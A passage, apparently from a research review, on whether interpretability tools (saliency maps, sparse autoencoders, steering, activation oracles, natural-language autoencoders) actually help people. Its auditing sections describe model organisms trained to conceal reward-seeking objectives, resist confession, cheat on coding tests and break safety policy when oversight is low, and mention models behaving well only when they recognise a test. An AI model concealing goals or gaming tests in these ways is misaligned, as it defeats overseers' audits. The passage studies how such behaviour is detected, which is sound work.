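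These results are better evidence of usefulness than a similarity score, because people had to reach a correct conclusion about the model. The task was still easier than real debugging. Participants chose from eight options that included the right answer, and the synthesis methods started from the class that the trojan produced. An engineer who suspected nothing would have to examine all 1,000 classes and describe each trigger without a list. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong links between the trigger and the model's answer, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find. For the same reason, they do not treat failure on 12 trojans as strong evidence that a tool has no value.

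## Whether standard scores predict benefit on a task

Experiments with people, such as the trojan surveys, are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare tools by a proxy score, an automatic measure used in place of performance on the actual task. Examples include how well a saliency map overlaps the object in a photograph and how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. Choosing a tool by its proxy score makes sense only if tools with better scores also help more on the task.

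To check this, researchers need to measure the proxy score and the task benefit of several tools, then calculate the correlation between the two across tools. Small samples make this correlation hard to estimate. If a study of six tools finds a correlation of 0.7, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.96. Noise is also a problem, because it pulls the observed correlation toward zero:

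observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the benefit measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between tools that is not random error. If it is 0.5 for both measures, a true correlation of 0.8 will be measured as 0.4. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the proxy is poor, or only that the study was too small or noisy to tell. A strong correlation would not show that any of the tools is useful, since the best one may still perform worse than a simpler method.

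### Saliency maps and the people who use them

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier had labeled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some people also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made by a program that ignores the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class (the nearest neighbors). A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments:

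| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM had passed weight randomization and often did well on automatic scores, but here it barely helped people. Nearest neighbors were significantly better than Grad-CAM on everyday images. On dog breeds, people shown either nearest neighbors or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used nearest neighbors averaged 76.7 percent on everyday images, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who used Grad-CAM.

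The maps seem more helpful on unaltered everyday photographs when the results are weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. A rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was 80.8 percent accurate. People were 84.8 percent accurate when they saw only the confidence score, and up to 88.8 percent accurate when they also saw a map. But the prominent-object map brought a similar gain, so the maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by explaining the classifier.

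Nguyen and colleagues then tested three proxy scores that compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the scores' correlations with users' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Each correlation is across images for a single method, so it does not show whether methods with better scores help more. The correlations are also noisy, because as few as two people judged each combination of image and explanation. Still, a weak link makes sense, because maps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right, which improves the score but does not help users spot a mistake.

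A larger experiment comes closer to measuring the correlation across tools. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and analyzed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied a classifier's predictions on 15 images over three sessions, with or without saliency maps. After each session, they predicted its output on seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in an image, regardless of the classifier.

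The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had studied without maps, then combined the sessions into one utility score. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. Asterisks mark significant improvements:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
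| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this more than any other method did. The plain gradient was one of the two least helpful methods on that task but tied for the most helpful on leaves. No method helped on foxes, where half the predictions shown were wrong.

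Colin and colleagues tested a standard faithfulness score as a proxy for utility. The score is computed by removing the pixels a method ranks highest and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. They found only a weak relation between faithfulness and utility, possibly a negative one, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Because they had only six methods per task, and the methods did not really differ in utility on the fox task, there is too little data to show that pursuing faithfulness does harm. Still, the results show that we should not assume a method with a better faithfulness score is more useful.

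A different measure did track utility. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. For instance, knowing that a classifier uses the ears doesn't reveal whether their shape or width matters. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks, and they proposed it after seeing the results.

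### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Developers of SAEs have mostly compared them by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training probes. Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between two classes of text. They hoped this would prevent probes from learning accidental patterns when good training data was scarce.

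Kantamneni and colleagues simulated an engineer who trains several kinds of probe on a dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured how much the engineer's results on test data improve when SAE probes are among the options. This improvement is close to the definition of usefulness because it is the gain over the best available alternative.

Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average across 113 datasets. With plenty of balanced data, an engineer who could choose SAE probes would have used one for 14 datasets and done slightly worse overall. Adding them did not help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with ordinary logistic regression. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase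 "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that combined features from the whole text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6 percent of the time. That fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also used the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over the same period, so the team warns in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

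Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse. The team decided to deprioritize basic SAE research, partly because of this result.

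### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text toward a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The directions that best detect a concept might also steer best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model rates the output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Some of the average results were:

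| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simple calculation beat the SAE on both tasks. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either method.

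Detection scores predicted steering scores poorly. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing the SAE feature that detected each concept best raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Across the nine methods tested on both tasks, the rank correlation between average detection and steering scores is about 0.33. With so few methods, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

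For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's auto-interpretability score with its steering score. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Tau was 0.30 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, tau averaged only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. A developer choosing between two SAEs of similar sparsity would therefore learn little about steering from their interpretability scores.

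Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation disappears once they select the features that most change the model's confidence in its next word. But their figure, −0.07, is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. An SAE that already steered well could gain less in percentage terms and still steer best, so this figure doesn't show that interpretability stops mattering.

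The selection itself more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, which suggests that the AxBench result partly reflects poor choices of features. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that their automatic labels for SAE features often described single words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled data to select and describe features, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original AxBench tests, far above the SAE's 0.165 but well below prompting. The improvement also required labeled data, whereas a main attraction of SAEs is that they can be trained without it.

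### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs object that detecting a known concept is the wrong test, because linear probes are designed for cases where an engineer already has labeled examples, such as harmful prompts. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued in response to the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not make probes generalize better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and exclude irrelevant features.

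Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a version of this, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. On two of three datasets, excluding the lowest-ranked features raised the probe's score on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar texts.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and that most successes were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Another participant in the discussion agreed that SAEs could suggest hypotheses but thought it unclear whether they did so better than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Researchers can test this directly by auditing language models.

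Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find problems in two datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. Another responded to punctuation and revealed that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a period. They later found that logistic regression could have revealed both problems. The grammar feature identified mislabeled sentences better than logistic regression, but its accuracy over all sentences was about the same, so it must have made more mistakes on the correctly labeled ones.

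Marks sees more promise in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, without labeled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

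### Finding a fact and changing it

Even an apparently accurate account of where a model stores information may not help someone change it. Causal tracing tries to locate a fact in a language model. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the representation of "Space Needle" lowers this probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. The layers that restore the most probability presumably carry the fact.

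Developers of editing methods had used such results to decide which layers to change. Hase and colleagues checked whether this works for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, knew. They used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, and measured success as

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability).

Both probabilities are for the false answer. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

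These percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the result held for other editing methods and measures of success. When Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict success, though much less well than the choice of layer did.

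They do not conclude that causal tracing locates facts wrongly, since a model may carry a fact in one layer and still respond to a change made in another. Their result shows that other research often lacks a comparison. Scientists often support a claim about location by editing that location and seeing the model's behavior change, but scientists can't tell whether the location mattered unless they also edit other locations.

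### Checking the scores themselves

A proxy can't predict anything well if it is mostly noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of them measure the effect of deleting features:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for other classes still work.
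- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to gender are deleted.

Chanin first computed each score five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The sae-probes score, which measures sparse probing on 113 datasets, varied by about 0.2 percent of its average. The TPP score with 50 deleted features varied by 23 percent of its average. For a single run of each to distinguish two SAEs reliably, their TPP scores would have to differ by 0.083, which is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

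Retraining the SAEs added more noise to the scores. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs three times each and calculated 34 measures. Only seven separated the designs with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL, a causal editing test. On several other measures, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs, so a developer who trained each design once would have chosen between them largely by luck.

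A sound score should also rise as an SAE trains. TPP and SCR both fell during training when 500 features were deleted. SCR also fell at its standard setting of ten deleted features for two SAEs in a separate set of four with very different designs.

Finally, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Each SAE had room for only 4,096, so it should mostly have learned the most common ones. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true features. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 features for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted features for TPP and SCR:

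| Score | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP scores matched the ground truth more closely for rare features, which the SAEs were too small to learn, than for common ones. SCR gave higher scores to worse SAEs when it deleted many features. Even at its standard setting, SCR ranked an ideal SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

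Chanin advises researchers to stop using TPP and SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores, though it still separates similar designs poorly. Chanin could not test RAVEL or auto-interpretability on the artificial data because both need natural language. Reconstruction error separated SAEs most clearly, but Korznikov and colleagues had found that SAEs can reconstruct data well while missing most of its true features.

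Sae-probes uses the same 113 datasets on which Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall benefit from SAE probes. It can therefore help a developer choose the better of two SAEs even when an ordinary probe would outperform both.

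## Auditing language models with and without the tool

An audit measures usefulness more directly than a proxy score does. Researchers train a hidden behavior into a language model and compare how often investigators with different tools find it. The design resembles the experiments with bugs planted in image classifiers, but investigators can also question a language model. Its answers may reveal the behavior without any interpretability tool, so questioning is the baseline that a tool has to beat.

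### The auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting active SAE features, although SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game.

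The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective with SAEs among their tools, but not how much the SAEs contributed. Four teams are too few to compare tools. With three successes out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent. People also can't play again once they know the answer. Later studies use AI agents as investigators because an agent can start afresh any number of times.

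### The elicitation confounder

Suppose investigators with an interpretability tool discover a model's hidden rule and investigators without it do not. The tool may be less useful than this result suggests, because the second group might have discovered the rule by asking the model to explain its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark that controls for it.

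They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to decide, by a hidden rule, whether to buy a car, choose a movie or violate a safety policy. Each input lists ten facts, called fields, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, whatever the other seven fields contain. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95 percent of test inputs.

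A third of the models also learned to give the true rule as their reason, and another third learned to give a false reason that mentioned only irrelevant fields. The rest were not trained to explain themselves.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's decisions, together with the tool's output on those inputs, and asked it to infer the rule. GPT-4.1 then used the inferred rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. To question a model, the researchers started its answer with its decision and the word "because", then let it continue. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

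| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Questioning the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP is a variant of gradient attribution that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The circuit tracer maps the features that seem to lead to the output.

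The results for models with true explanations illustrate the confounder. RelP was 6.4 points more accurate than the examples alone, which would normally count as evidence that the tool is useful. But questioning the model was more accurate still, so an auditor of these models would not need RelP.

RelP was the best tool when the models gave no explanation or a false one, beating the examples alone by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively. The plain gradient beat them by 2.9 and 2.6 points. The SAE features, logit lens and circuit tracer did not reliably help in any condition. Questioning a model that gave false explanations was slightly worse than not questioning it.

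RelP's advantage looks smaller against a stronger black-box baseline. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those inconsistent with the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1 percent on models without explanations and 78.5 percent on those with false ones, only 2.6 and 0.2 points below RelP. The program has an unfair advantage, because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. Even so, its scores suggest that better analysis of the same ten examples could provide much of what RelP adds.

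Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the input itself already provide. Then

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

If I = 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If questioning reveals the whole rule, I = 0 and no tool can add anything.

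The gradient methods helped because they identified the right fields. The researchers compared the fields in each inferred rule with those in the true rule using the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing fields. On models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. Accuracy rose less because GPT-5.1 still had to work out thresholds, such as a risk above 70, from ten examples. When the rule used four fields, no tool's accuracy was much above 60 percent.

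An analysis of the tools' scores supports this explanation. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the SAE methods and the logit lens, it explained less than 3 percent. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was scoring, regardless of whether the model used that field.

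The researchers trust the negative results more than the positive ones, but both have limits. A gradient method can score each field by adding up the gradients for the few words in the prompt that correspond to it, but a hidden goal in a real model may not correspond to particular words. The researchers did not tune the SAEs, logit lens or circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, so tuned versions might do better. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the best methods and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

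### When investigators miss the evidence

Pando gives the investigator the tool's output automatically, but investigators in a real audit have to choose what to ask and which results to pursue. Sheshadri and colleagues studied this kind of choice with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method on half.

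The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The most successful tools were black-box tools that used a second language model to generate up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The agent succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs with a tool that had the target model continue text without chat formatting, 53.2 percent with one that had the target write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and 51.6 percent with one that supplied the first words of the target's answers.

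The researchers also tested five white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a model trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle reveals the word.

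White-box tools helped most with models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. Their average success rate on these models was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. They made little difference for models that were trained on conversations and had the same weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

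The comparison somewhat favors the black-box tools. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracle returned results for a fixed set of 50 prompts, while the best black-box tools could produce new outputs whenever the agent asked, guided by its hints. But the white-box successes also need to be compared with a good baseline. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, adding SAEs raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the black-box tools led to 15 successes and the activation oracle to 14. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used while developing the tools.

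Sheshadri and colleagues separately checked whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of the behavior. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent neglected good tools. When they offered text completion without the automatic prompts, the agent did not use it at all in two-thirds of runs.

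Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models toward honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. In other cases the agent saw the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. SAE features pointed to programming competitions and their input formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

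A tool can therefore fail an audit because the investigator uses its output poorly, and a more capable agent might do better with the same output. This probably does not explain all the failures, since SAEs and the logit lens still did not help in Pando, which used a stronger model and gave it the output directly.

### Predicting behavior that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behavior that arose without deliberate training. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to ordinary prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed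 the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names had caused the error.

Each experiment of this kind can become a yes-or-no test question about whether the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. The researchers left out results between those limits. They also removed questions with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

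The predictor is a separate language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments. It reads the conversation, a description of the behavior and its frequency, and the proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the answer is yes. In the tool conditions, it can also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) up to five times.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the last of these in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

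The table shows the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing would score 0.5:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

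None of the tools improved any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output for Opus. The tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The tools also showed no benefit for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools' output improved the predictions on some questions and worsened them on others. It usually described both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but it rarely connected the two. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, the NLA's output contained the causal link for only three. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation changed the score by only 0.001.

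In one of the misleading cases, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing it there eliminated the behavior. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name, so it wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

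Descriptions from NLAs and activation oracles may also reveal little about a model's internals. An NLA can learn to reconstruct activations well from false descriptions. A forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports that an NLA whose training began with implausible statements reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary ones, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an activation oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then reading that text. In that case, an auditor who already has the text would learn nothing new from the answer.

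CHIVE does not test these tools where they should be most valuable. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so there is no practical need to predict the result. The researchers chose such questions because they could check the answers. Marks, who supervised the work, writes in a comment on the forum post about it, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the test was fair and the result lowered his estimate of the tools' usefulness. But he expects interpretability to help more when experiments on prompts are impractical. For example, a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, and it is hard to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone.

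Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In a blog post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues write that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone.

Defenders of NLAs, like those of SAEs, argue that the tools are good for generating hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of an odd behavior. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggestion was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle whether NLAs are useful for generating hypotheses, and a tool might still help in searching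 thousands of transcripts for unnoticed behavior.

### Planted and natural behaviors

The same kinds of tool have done better on planted behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with NLAs outperformed baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to find because fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. For instance, an auditor of the secret-word model can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. That strategy fails when the cause of a behavior is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name.

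Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations that are very easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first few words of random web text before and after fine-tuning. Steering a model with the average difference made it produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipes when it was steered this way and asked for something unrelated. Agents with this information were over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only prompt the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

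Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method alone can affect how often a tool succeeds. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military discussions. For each behavior, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the behavior about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Activation oracles led to a correct identification of the behavior 41.1 percent of the time on average, but only 16.3 percent when a model had learned the behavior by imitating the answers of another model that already had it.

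They also mixed examples of the behavior into data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviors arise. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. Adding unrelated data to ordinary fine-tuning had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, activation oracles became clearly less accurate in two, became clearly more accurate in two, and stayed about as accurate in four.

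A tool may therefore do well on planted behaviors because the training method made them easy to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors. CHIVE avoids this problem, but most of its behaviors are simple mistakes or odd choices that the model has no reason to hide. None of these studies tests a tool on a behavior that is natural, concealed and already known to the researchers, which is the case that matters most for safety.

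### Replicating published findings

Another test with a known answer is whether an AI agent can reproduce a published finding about a model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it ran experiments to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then judged how well its explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

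Claude may have been able to produce some of the answers without the tools. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without any data, it listed specific components and their published roles. The judge also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For another task, Claude showed no obvious memory of the paper but guessed a similar algorithm from the task alone. Success on these tasks might therefore come from memory or a good guess rather than from the tools.

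Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether Claude was using the evidence or relying on memory. An investigator that relied only on memory would do equally well with scrambled data. Claude's accuracy changed little until scrambled results made up more than about 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply, so it must have used the evidence to some extent. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

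The published explanations may also be incomplete or wrong. Earlier researchers described one component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts it gave that token the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers used the effects of these swaps to score how well an agent had grouped similar components, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit that completes sentences with names, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups scored 0.21 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. Memory can still help an agent choose the groups, but the score depends on the model's behavior, not on agreement with a paper.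 The score doesn't test the agent's written explanations, because a group can be correct even if the description of what it does is wrong.

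## How to build a graded evaluation

In a graded evaluation, researchers start with tests that can reject a bad tool in an afternoon, then move on to tests that may take months. At each stage, they claim only as much as the tests so far support.

Few researchers work this way. For *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers on interpretability methods. About 86 percent of the papers used a single method, and most reported only one to three cases in which the method's output matched known biology. Fewer than 3 percent tested an interpretation with a laboratory experiment.

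### Six stages

| Stage | Claim that a pass supports | Main way to be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence on the model | The output changes when the model changes | The changes may tell users nothing | A few extra runs |
| 2. Advantage over a null model | The tool finds more in a trained model than in one with nothing to find | The null model may be too easy to beat | Dozens of runs on null models |
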